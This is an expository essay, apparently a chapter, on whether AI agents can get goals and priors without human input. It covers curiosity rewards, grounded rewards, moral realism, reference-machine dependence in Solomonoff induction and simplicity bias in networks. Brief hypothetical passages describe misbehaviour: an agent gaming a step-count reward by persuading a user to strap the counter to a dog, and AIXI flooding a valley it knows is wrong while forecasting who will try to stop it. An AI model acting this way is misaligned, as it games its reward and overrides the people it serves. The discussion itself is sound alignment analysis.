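These agents are too demanding to run, but researchers have tested simpler versions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. The researchers used the older rule of rewarding prediction error. At each step, the agent predicted a summary of the next screen, and its reward was the squared difference between the predicted summary and the actual one.

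The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, dying returned the agent to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well.

The agents often played well anyway. The researchers compared several ways of summarising the screen. With a network trained to work out the agent's last action, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. The figure was 70% with a network whose settings were random and fixed. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

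Beating random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matched the score because people design games to lead players from one novelty to the next. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball removes them, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious player has a reason to stay alive and keep hitting bricks. The agents' reward included no human judgement, but people had designed the games so that exploring would help players succeed.

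The researchers also tested the noisy television that had worried Schmidhuber and Orseau. They placed agents in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last one. Agents with only this reward never found it, while those that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal reliably after long training.

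Seven years later, Hou, An and Du (2025) still called exploration amid noise an open problem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their method returns to rewarding improvement. One network predicts the next observation, and a second learns how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of that earlier error minus the logarithm of the current one. For noise, the two errors are about equal, so the reward settles near zero.

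They tested it on a simulated car in a valley, dividing its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counting how many the agent visited. The new method reached 76.5% of the cells. The older method, curiosity based on prediction error, reached 90.9% using the kind of summaries that worked best for Burda and colleagues. The researchers then added an action that froze the car and returned random numbers. The new method reached 67.0%, while the older one fell to 12.8%. Rewarding progress thus solves much of the noise problem, though the agent explores less than with the older method when there is no noise. The test measured how widely the agent explored, but not whether the places it reached were worth reaching.

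### Rewards grounded in experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that agents take their goals from measured results. Silver led the AlphaZero project, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. They expect future agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. People now often train a language model by rating its answers, so a rater would judge a cake recipe by reading it. A "grounded" reward would come from baking the cake and asking someone who ate it. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

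According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, their example of the new approach is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by submitting proofs to a program that checks them, so nobody had to grade each attempt.

Measurements can correct human misjudgements about what works, but somebody has to choose which measurements count and how. A river gauge gives a fully grounded signal, yet the town would want the reward to fall as the water rises, and the farmer would want the opposite. Silver and Sutton leave this choice to the user, so their proposal still depends on human input. The user states a goal, and a neural network learns to combine measurements into a suitable reward, which it adjusts in response to feedback.

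Critics doubt that the arrangement would be safe. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI may well consist of agents that learn from reward, but strongly disagrees that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare. For example, an agent rewarded for a user's daily steps could earn reward by persuading him to strap the step counter to his dog. *Experience Is More Than Reward* supports using measurements to expose errors in what a system has copied from people, but objects that people learn much of what they know from others through language. An AI system that also learned this way would need more human input.

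### Moral realism and Harman's challenge

Curiosity and measurement produce rankings that someone could reasonably reject. Moral realists, by contrast, hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, an AI system might discover moral truths much as it discovers new theorems, and people would not have to supply its values. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for instance, thought that anyone who reflected would see that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the Universe". A system that reached this conclusion would have a ranking with a real claim to be called good.

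Gilbert Harman set out the main difficulty in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a trail of vapor in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of what she saw includes a proton, so her observation is evidence for protons. A man turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and immediately judges that this is wrong. We can explain his judgement by what the children are doing to the cat and by his upbringing and psychology. Harman argued that we don't need the fact that burning the cat is wrong, since the man would have reacted the same way without it.

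If Harman is right, observations cannot shift the odds between moral claims, just as no river reading could shift the odds between "dry is good" and "flood is good" in the previous section. A complete theory of everything a learner will observe would include what people say about right and wrong. Adding the claim that cruelty is wrong, or the claim that it is right, would not change the theory's forecasts, so the two versions would always keep their prior odds. Solomonoff's theory does not even distinguish between versions that make the same forecasts. The shortest program for the theory leaves out both moral claims, because including either would add bits without improving the forecasts.

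### Sturgeon's reply

In the 1980s, Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman that moral facts do explain some things. He pointed out that historians use them in explanations. For example, slavery was ancient, but strong opposition to it arose in Britain, France and North America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A standard explanation is that slavery in the British and French colonies in America, and later in the United States, was much worse than earlier forms. Sturgeon also questioned whether the man who saw the burning cat would have reacted the same way if the act had not been wrong. The act is wrong because it is deliberate cruelty, so for it not to be wrong, the scene would have to be different, and the man would then probably have judged it differently.

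Harman replied that this would be true even if wrongness had no effects. If a car's speedometer had not read 150, the car would probably not have left the road, but the reading did not cause the crash. Sturgeon's further argument is harder to dismiss. The physicist can see a proton in the vapor trail only because she already accepts a good deal of physics. If she may rely on background theory, it seems unfair to test moral claims without any.

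Some invented numbers show how far this helps. Consider three theories of a slave society:

- Theory A: slavery is unjust, and injustice provokes revolt.
- Theory B: slavery is just, and injustice provokes revolt.
- Theory C: slavery is just, and treating people as property provokes revolt.

Theories A and C give an 80% chance of a revolt in each decade, and theory B gives 20%. Three decades with revolts multiply the odds of A over B by 4³ = 64. So Sturgeon is right that, given a background theory, observation can support a moral claim. But revolts don't change the odds between A and C, however many there are.

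The best realist response appeals to simplicity. We believe in protons because one short theory that includes them explains many effects we would otherwise have to list separately. The concept of injustice might do the same if it explained revolts, protests, guilt and failing institutions more briefly than a separate theory of each. A simplicity prior would then favor the theory that includes injustice, and the learner might discover it as Schmidhuber's agent discovers gravity. Several realists, including Richard Boyd and Peter Railton, have described moral properties roughly this way, as complex natural properties whose effects we can study.

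This is a good reason to expect a capable learner to acquire moral concepts. But it learns that a certain pattern of treatment leads to certain results, and that theory compresses the data equally well whether the learner's goal is to prevent the pattern or to bring it about.

A realist can also deny that moral knowledge has to come from observation, since we know that there are infinitely many primes without observing it. Harman answered that science needs mathematics to explain what we observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly. A proof also starts from axioms, and logic alone can't choose between "suffering is bad" and "suffering is good" as the first axiom of a moral theory. David Enoch defends realism differently in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He argues that we can't seriously deliberate about what to do without assuming that some answers are better than others,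 and that this justifies belief in such truths as much as their usefulness in explanation would. If his argument works, it gives a deliberating agent reason to think there is a right answer, but doesn't show what that answer is.

### Whether moral knowledge would motivate the agent

Philosophers disagree about whether a learner that came to know the moral facts would care about them. Internalists believe that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. According to Michael Smith in *The Moral Problem* (1994), someone who judges that an act is right is motivated to do it, unless she is irrational in a practical sense. Externalists such as David Brink reply that we can easily imagine an amoralist, who knows exactly what morality requires but is not motivated to do it.

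AIXI would be an amoralist by design. Suppose it is certain that flooding the valley is wrong, and that it receives a reward of 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise. It chooses actions only by expected reward, so it floods the valley. Its moral knowledge affects its plan only by improving its forecasts, for example about who will try to stop it. An internalist could say that AIXI is irrational, or that it doesn't really hold moral beliefs, but neither description changes what it does.

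It is therefore hard for realists to show both that a learner would discover moral facts and that it would be moved by them. A learner can find moral facts in its data if they are natural facts of the kind Boyd and Railton describe, but it could know them and remain indifferent. If instead no rational agent could know moral facts without being moved by them, it is unclear how a learner that updates only on observations would find them.

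Designers could fill the first gap by giving the agent the goal of doing whatever is right. This goal is better than curiosity in one important respect, since if realism is true, an agent that achieved it would be doing what is actually good. But people would still have chosen the goal, and the agent would still need evidence about what is right. If no observation or argument could shift the odds between its moral hypotheses, it would have to act on whatever odds its prior assigned.

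## How much the choice of reference machine matters

In the valley example, changing the reference machine alone reversed a preference between "dry is good" and "flood is good". Supporters usually reply that changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant. This is true and has a short proof. The dispute is over how large the constant is and whether data can make up for it.

### The invariance theorem

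Let U and V be two universal machines, and let t be a code that makes U imitate V:

U(tp) = V(p) for every program p

Solomonoff called such a code "translation instructions", and a programmer today would call it an interpreter. Let c be the length of the shortest one. The invariance theorem is that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof starts with the shortest program p that prints x on V, which has length K_V(x). With t in front of p, U prints x from a program of c + K_V(x) bits. The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than that, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c. Swapping the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′, where c′ is the length of the shortest translator in the other direction. Neither constant depends on x, and the same argument works for hypotheses.

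Kolmogorov, who proved a similar result independently, doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily. He guessed that reasonable choices would give complexities that differ "by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits" (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. If the shortest program for the novel has five million bits, a difference of 500 bits is one part in ten thousand.

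The same difference looks much larger when expressed as odds. Adding 300 bits to a hypothesis's program lowers its prior weight by a factor of 2^300, or about 10^90.

### From program lengths to odds

Suppose a learner is comparing hypotheses A and B. On U, the logarithm of the prior odds in favor of A is K_U(B) − K_U(A) bits, and on V it is K_V(B) − K_V(A). Subtracting one from the other gives

[K_U(B) − K_V(B)] + [K_V(A) − K_U(A)] ≤ c + c′

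because the theorem limits the left bracket to c and the right one to c′. Two machines can therefore disagree about the log-odds by up to c + c′ bits.

For example, suppose hypothesis A is that a coin is two-headed, hypothesis B is that it is fair, and the translators are 10 and 12 bits long. A might take 40 bits on U and 52 on V, while B takes 50 on U and 40 on V. With these invented lengths, A is 10 bits shorter than B on U but 12 bits longer on V, a disagreement of 22 bits, which is the largest the theorem allows. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so it provides one bit of evidence.

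| Heads in a row | Odds of two-headed to fair, using U | Odds of two-headed to fair, using V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 4,096 |
| 12 | 4.2 million to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 22 | 4.3 billion to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

The learner using V needs 22 heads to become as confident as the learner using U was at the start. The two still differ by 22 bits, because Bayes' rule adds the same evidence to both, but both are now more than 99.9% sure. If each translator were 300 bits long, the learner using V could need 600 heads.

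An approximation trained on one machine's prior can also perform worse when the machine changes. Li and Teng scale each machine's weights to sum to 1, and find that a hypothesis can then have up to 4^c times as much weight on one machine as on the other, where c is the length in bits of the longer translator between them. For a 10-bit translator, that is a factor of about a million. A predictor that is nearly ideal on average for one machine still has a guarantee for the other, but the guarantee's constants grow exponentially with c.

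The theorem doesn't limit how long the translators can be. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts with an ordinary machine and a string s of a million coin tosses, to which the machine gives a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000). It then defines a bad machine that prints s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the bad machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The bad machine is universal, yet it gives s a probability of at least 1/2. It needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one.

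Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines, the difference in complexity per bit approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. But a learner with a particular body of data already has a fixed sequence, and choosing the machines afterwards can make the difference any size.

### Grue emeralds

The two learners above could settle their disagreement by tossing, because the results would favor one coin over the other. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman described hypotheses that the evidence so far cannot separate. Call an emerald "grue" if it is among the first thousand examined and is green, or if it comes later and is blue. (Goodman used a date, but counting is simpler.) If the first thousand emeralds are all green, they are also all grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds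 are grue" fit the record equally well but predict different colors for the next emerald.

"Grue" sounds contrived to us because its definition mentions a number. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue up to the thousandth emerald and green afterwards) would have to define "green" as "grue up to the thousandth and bleen afterwards", so our word would sound contrived to them for the same reason.

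A reference machine can favour either language. If 1 stands for green and 0 for blue, an ordinary machine might need 15 bits for "print 1s for ever" and 35 for the grue sequence, "print a thousand 1s, then 0s for ever". With a filter that flips every output bit after the thousandth, the 15-bit program prints the grue sequence and the 35-bit program prints 1s for ever. The filtered machine is still universal, because a program can compensate for the filter.

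The ordinary machine favors green by a factor of 2^20, or about a million to one, and the filtered machine favors grue by the same factor. Translating between the machines need only take about 20 bits, so they are close by Kolmogorov's standard. Yet seeing a thousand emeralds doesn't help decide between the hypotheses, because both gave each observed color a probability of 1, so the learner with the filtered machine is still almost certain that the next emerald will be blue.

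If the 1,001st emerald is green, the learner loses about 20 bits and immediately drops the grue hypothesis. Solomonoff's error bound holds, since the wrong machine adds only a limited amount to the total loss. But the bound still allows a serious error on that one emerald, so it helps little when a great deal depends on that prediction.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words, such as "green", that people have often used in successful predictions. This rule is sensible, but it uses human practice to choose the language, which is a form of human input.

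### Actions that hide their own mistakes

Unlike a forecaster, an agent may act on a mistaken belief in a way that prevents it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct the belief. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI therefore has no general invariance theorem, and constructs two universal priors that make AIXI behave badly.

The **indifference prior** is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Suppose m is 3 and the agent chooses between two levers at each step. On the new machine, every program begins with three extra bits, one for each step. A 0 leaves the levers as they are for that step, and a 1 swaps them. The rest is an ordinary program. Writing s for the opening bits and a for the agent's actions, the new mixture is

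ξ′(percepts | a) = Σ_s 2^(−m) · ξ(percepts | a with the swaps in s)

As s runs through all eight possible openings, the swapped actions run through all eight possible series of pulls, so the sum is the same whatever the agent does. The agent also learns nothing about how the levers are connected at step two from finding out how they were connected at step one, so it can't do better by adapting. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

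This machine is easy to dismiss, and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural. Its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps, so if the agent lives for a million steps, every program needs a million extra bits. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

The **dogmatic prior** is more troubling. It makes AIXI follow almost any policy we like:

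1. Choose a policy π that a program can carry out, such as "always pull the left lever".
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the usual mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After any other action, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.
3. Combine the two as ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. This is still a universal mixture, because every hypothesis in ξ keeps some weight.

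While the agent pulls the left lever, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1, just as the odds between green and grue stayed the same. The agent therefore remains 99% sure that pulling the right lever leads to hell. If rewards average between 0 and 1, the agent can expect at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, from the right lever. It keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. If the left lever pays 0.02 on average, the agent never tries the right one, even if the right one would pay 1 every time.

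Leike and Hutter also consider a task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right.

The translator from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one is very short. With ε at 0.01, 7 extra bits are enough to run any ordinary program on the dogmatic machine. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, but it can also be short if the policy is simple. A forecaster could undo a 7-bit bias with seven well-chosen coin tosses, but the dogmatic agent might run for a billion steps without undoing it, because it will not pull the lever that would give it the evidence it needs.

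An agent with a dogmatic prior does learn what happens when it follows its own policy, and its forecasts of the resulting rewards converge to the truth. In some environments, the prior also does no lasting harm. Leike and Hutter give the example of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can always get back to any situation it has left. If the agent also looks further and further ahead over time, its policy approaches the best one. Many real mistakes, such as flooding a valley, are harder to reverse.

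### Intelligence relative to a machine

The Legg–Hutter score, on which AIXI ranks first by definition, is the average

Υ(π) = Σ_i w(ν_i) · V(π in ν_i)

where V is the reward that policy π can expect in environment ν_i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights w come from a reference machine. Leike and Hutter ask what happens if the agent and the test use different machines.

In one case, the test stays the same and the agent's prior changes. Some computable policy scores close to the lowest possible mark, because a program can copy the worst agent's actions for as many steps as matter to the score. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow that policy, so AIXI can score almost as low as possible even with a universal prior and perfect planning.

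In the other case, the agent stays the same and the examiner changes the test. Suppose AIXI would start by pulling the left lever. The examiner gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment that pays a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the left lever, and 1 forever if it starts with anything else. The remaining 0.001 goes to the usual mixture. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. In a similar way, an examiner can choose a machine on which an agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible intelligence score.

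A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard needs no weights on the environments, and Hutter had proved that AIXI meets it on any reference machine. But every policy meets it, so it can't show that AIXI is better than any other policy. If a rival acts differently from a given policy at some point, we can define an environment that rewards the policy for ever after its action there and punishes the rival for its own. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

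### More data and more background knowledge

Supporters can repeat that the forecasts of any two universal priors converge, so the choice of machine affects forecasting only while data are scarce. *Realism about the external world* (2026) builds on this idea by counting as predictions of its theory only those that hold for every universal machine. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, another 1 becomes almost certain whichever machine is used.

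However, how long is "long enough" depends on the universal machine. For any particular number of 1s, some universal machine assigns a high probability to a 0 next. The filtered machine made the same kind of prediction after a thousand green emeralds. According to Sterkenburg, for any two of these forecasters there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although a computable source has zero probability of producing one. Neth's dilemma implies that the approximations a real system could run may not converge at all.

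Hutter suggests putting existing knowledge, such as the whole of science, before the new data. This should also make the choice of machine matter less, because the existing knowledge would remove much of the difference between the machines' predictions before the new data begin. Alternatively, the learner can receive this knowledge as an additional input, which shortens the program for any hypothesis the knowledge helps to describe. This second method suits knowledge in the form of theories rather than earlier observations.

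Background knowledge would help correct for many odd reference machines. Suppose a machine favored patterns that switch after the thousandth item in any series. Science contains many series that continued past their thousandth item without switching, and each would be evidence against those patterns. But background knowledge wouldn't help with Goodman's version, in which the switch happens on a future date. If the switch comes next January, all existing scientific data predate it and so provide no evidence against it.

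Supplying background knowledge also gives up part of the claim that the system needs no human input, because people did the experiments and wrote down the results. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that supplying this knowledge is equivalent to choosing a different reference machine. For any universal machine that can consult a finite store of background information, there is another that has the information built in and makes the same predictions.

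The same paper proposes that researchers agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Everyone could still write programs in a favorite language and count the interpreter as part of their background information. A shared machine would make results easier to compare, and a well-chosen one would keep the constants in the paper's theorems small. But the agreement would still be a human design choice, and it gives no reason to expect the machine to suit the world.

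### The search for a natural machine

Ideally, we would have a reason for preferring one machine. Hutter has suggested that natural machines are those with short translators between them, which would exclude Müller's bad machine. But the test needs a starting machine, and Leike and Hutter observe that it only moves the choice to that machine. A dogmatic machine with a simple policy might also pass the test, since its translators can be short.

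Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He reasoned that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to imitate, as his bad machine is. He imagined a random walk among all universal machines. After reading one bit, a machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and that other machine may also be universal. If both 0 and 1 lead to universal machines, the walk picks one with equal probability. If only one does, the walk goes there. Müller hoped that in the long run the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine. Those shares would be natural weights, and averaging over the machines with them would give a prior that didn't depend on any single machine.

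Müller proved that no such shares exist. His counterexample is a series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, where machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine; otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of moving along the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least a 28% chance of staying in the series forever and never coming back. He compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

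Leaving out the troublesome machines does not solve the problem. Some smaller collections have stable shares, but Müller shows that no collection can be the uniquely natural one. If we rename the outputs of every machine in a working collection by the same reversible rule, such as the filter that turned green into grue, the machines imitate one another exactly as before. The renamed collection therefore works equally well, even though it assigns the old probabilities to different strings.

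Müller's physical example is a box of gas. To describe its state as a string, someone might list the particles' positions first and then their velocities, or the other way round. The same state can have a different complexity in each format. He thinks this ambiguity affects every attempt to remove the constants, and that all of them will fail.

His argument is convincing against any criterion based only on how machines imitate one another. It doesn't rule out a criterion based on facts about the world, such as which operations are physically easy to carry out. Such a criterion might pick out a good machine, but the prior would then contain a substantial assumption about physics that someone would have to supply.

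Stricter definitions of a universal machine have not narrowed the choice either. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's shortest programs be at most a constant longer than those of any other machine. Solomonoff required that any other machine's programs run on the universal machine once a fixed translator is put in front of them. Bauwens and colleagues prove that, for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, both rules allow the same set of complexity functions. A shortest program never starts with a very long run of 0s, because such a program could be described more briefly. A designer can therefore take any machine that meets Kolmogorov's rule and reserve programs that start with such a run for a machine that meets Solomonoff's. The combined machine then meets Solomonoff's rule too, and every string keeps the same complexity.

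### Making the agent explore

A dogmatic agent never tries the other lever, but its designers could make it explore. BayesExp, the agent from the previous section, explores as long as it expects to learn enough. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Once it has pulled the right lever and received a reward of 1, it knows that the lever does not lead to hell.

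Leike and Hutter are cautious about this solution. BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also odd, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap, where it soon does as well as is still possible, even though that may be very poor.

Some actions really do lead to disasters that can't be undone. An agent that controls a sluice gate should not open it just to confirm that the valley will flood. Until the agent acts, everything it has seen can fit an unfounded fear as well as a well-founded one. Forced exploration removes the unfounded fear, but only by making the agent disregard well-founded fears too. Telling them apart in advance takes some knowledge of which actions are irreversible, which people could provide, for instance by describing what happened in other valleys.

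### Averaging over machines

Perhaps nobody needs to choose a single machine. A learner could spread its belief over all of them and let the data decide which ones work best. Nathan Young developed this idea in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. A hyperprior H gives each universal machine U_i a weight, and the learner uses the average

P_H(x) = Σ_i H(U_i) · P_(U_i)(x)

where P_(U_i) is the Solomonoff prior on machine U_i. After each sequence in a dataset, the learner updates the machines' weights by Bayes' rule, so machines that predicted well gain ground on the others.

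This has an advantage over ordinary Solomonoff induction, which treats its data as one long sequence and never changes its machine. If machine U_μ generates the dataset, the learner's total extra loss is at most −log₂ H(U_μ) bits, so the average extra loss per sequence shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If many mines each keep a record of emeralds, and the emeralds stay green past the thousandth, the filtered machine soon loses nearly all its weight.

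But Young also proves that the average is a Solomonoff prior on some universal machine. Each Solomonoff prior is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, so averaging such priors gives another mixture, in which each hypothesis has the average of its weights. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior can be written as an average of this kind, so averaging leaves exactly the same range of priors to choose from.

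For example, one of the two emerald machines gives "all green" a weight of 2^(−15) and "all grue" a weight of 2^(−35), and the other does the reverse. Averaging them with equal weight in the hyperprior gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−16). If the learner's only data are a thousand green emeralds, it then gives even odds on the colour of the next one. It will predict green only if the hyperprior favours the ordinary machine. Young accepts that his method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

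### What would settle the question

Two results could settle how much the choice of reference machine matters. One is an independent criterion for what makes a machine natural, which would have to be based on something other than how machines imitate each other. The other is a proven limit on the length of translators between realistic programming languages, which would replace Kolmogorov's guess.

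For forecasting, a limit on c + c′ might be enough. Suppose that it never exceeded 1,000 bits for any two languages that people might seriously propose. A megabyte of data is 8 million bits. If one hypothesis predicts each bit of the data 0.001 bits better than another, it gains 8,000 bits of evidence, eight times what the choice of language could offset. The choice would then matter only where data are scarce or where the hypotheses have so far made the same predictions, as with grue.

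A limit on translator length would help agents much less, because a 7-bit translator is already enough to produce a dogmatic prior. Agents would need a criterion that excludes dogmatic machines but still allows for real dangers.

Even for forecasting, relying on realistic programming languages would not remove people from the process. Programmers designed these languages to make common tasks short to write, so the languages may give similar measures of simplicity partly because they reflect the same human ideas about which patterns are useful. An AI system that measured simplicity in one of them would start with some of those ideas.

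## What simplicity-biased systems have learned without human data

Neural networks, like programming languages, express some patterns more easily than others. A network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start random. Researchers can find out which patterns an untrained network tends to produce by setting its weights at random many times. They can also train a network only on computer-generated sequences and then test it on text, images or music. Both kinds of experiment show how much a simplicity bias can help a learner that has little or no human data.

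### What random networks compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven bits as input and return one bit. Seven bits have 128 possible combinations, so a rule that assigns an output to each combination can be written as a list of 128 bits. There are 2^128 such rules, or about 3 × 10^38. Some are simple, such as always returning 0 or returning the first input bit, but nearly all have no pattern that anyone could describe briefly.

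The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Simple rules came up again and again, whereas without a bias, almost certainly no rule would have come up twice. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the rule's complexity in bits. A universal prior weights rules in the same way. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues had reported the same kind of bias in a network with two hidden layers in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018).

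No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the researchers substituted a measure based on a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method goes through the list of outputs from left to right and starts a new piece whenever the bits stop repeating something earlier. More pieces mean higher complexity. The string 0101010101010101 breaks into three pieces: 0, 1 and one long repetition. A less regular string, 0001101001000101, breaks into six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. The method detects repetition but misses many other patterns, such as the digits of π.

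### What happens when the bias is weaker

To test whether a network's preference for simple rules causes it to predict well, Mingard and colleagues varied that preference and kept the rest of the network the same. In networks with tanh units, starting weights that are more spread out weaken the preference. They compared starting weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8, training each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no mistakes and then testing it on the other 64.

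About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any 64 training examples perfectly, so a learner with no bias could only guess at the remaining examples. The networks with the strong simplicity bias made far fewer errors than those with the weak one when the true rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

Even in those weakly biased networks, the simplest rules were about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule. This wasn't enough to offset the number of complex rules, which grows roughly as 2^K for complexity K. If the probability of each rule falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a rule of any complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the rules with 100 bits of complexity would together be 2^(0.2 × 50), or about a thousand, times as likely as those with 50 bits. Training would then usually end at a complex rule that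 happens to fit the examples.

Networks trained to recognize images also made more errors as the bias weakened, whether they learned from 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. The advantage of the strong bias shrank when the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the true rule more complex.

This is good evidence that a preference for simple rules helps networks learn from few examples, but not that the preference is enough on its own. Each network needed 64 correct answers to learn a rule, and in the image tests people had supplied the labels. People also chose the units, the number of layers and the spread of the starting weights, and a poor choice of spread was enough to lose much of the benefit. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias but not strengthen it much, so they could not test whether a stronger bias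 would help. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which arise during training.

### Training on the output of random programs

A network can also acquire a simplicity prior by training on artificial data. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs of limited length and running time on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output. The networks could then predict sequences from computational sources they had not trained on.

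Li and Teng explain why training a network on data from random programs should approximate Solomonoff induction. A network that minimises log loss has to match the frequencies in its training data. If nine in ten of the training sequences that begin with 010101 continue with 0, the best forecast is a 90% chance of 0. When random programs generate the data, those frequencies come from a simplicity prior over the programs, so the best forecasts are the ones Bayes' rule would give under that prior. The weights are fixed after training, so the network adapts to a new sequence only by using the part it has already received.

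In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested whether such training helps with real data. Bloem replaced the random programs with random LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time. Each LSTM turned random characters into a sequence with some regularities, and Bloem passed many of these sequences through other random LSTMs to add structure. Bloem then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long, and tested how well it predicted Wikipedia articles, a German book and computer code without further training.

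The transformer did better on every dataset than guessing evenly among the 256 possible characters, which has a loss of 8 bits per character. Bloem also compared it with a Markov model, which predicts each character from up to five preceding characters, using frequencies counted in the same passage. The transformer clearly beat the Markov model on the real-world data, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones.

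On most of the artificial datasets, however, the Markov model did better. One of these datasets repeatedly gives six random bits followed by the same six in reverse order. This makes half the characters fully predictable, but the transformer did not master the pattern. Bloem says that a truly universal model should have no trouble with such a task, and calls "universal" a slight overstatement for his own system.

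Bloem then trained the transformer further on Wikipedia or on Linux source code. It reached roughly the same performance as a transformer that started from random weights, but about a million examples sooner. That saving is small compared with the 20 million artificial examples used in pretraining, which Bloem leaves out of the comparison because the same pretraining could serve many later tasks. Leaving them out is reasonable only if people do reuse the pretraining.

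The main human choice in this experiment was the generator. Bloem also tried Grau-Moya's universal machine as the generator, but it did worse than the LSTMs. He offers two possible reasons. LSTMs run efficiently on graphics chips, so they can do more computation in the same time. Their bias may also suit natural language better. If the second reason is right, choosing LSTMs gave the transformer some useful information about language before it was trained on any text, much as a well-chosen reference machine would.

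### Searching for useful programs

Most random programs print nothing of interest, so training on them takes a lot of computation for little benefit. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to direct the search toward programs with more interesting output. A generator network wrote programs for a universal machine, and a learner network trained to predict what they printed. Both networks started from random weights.

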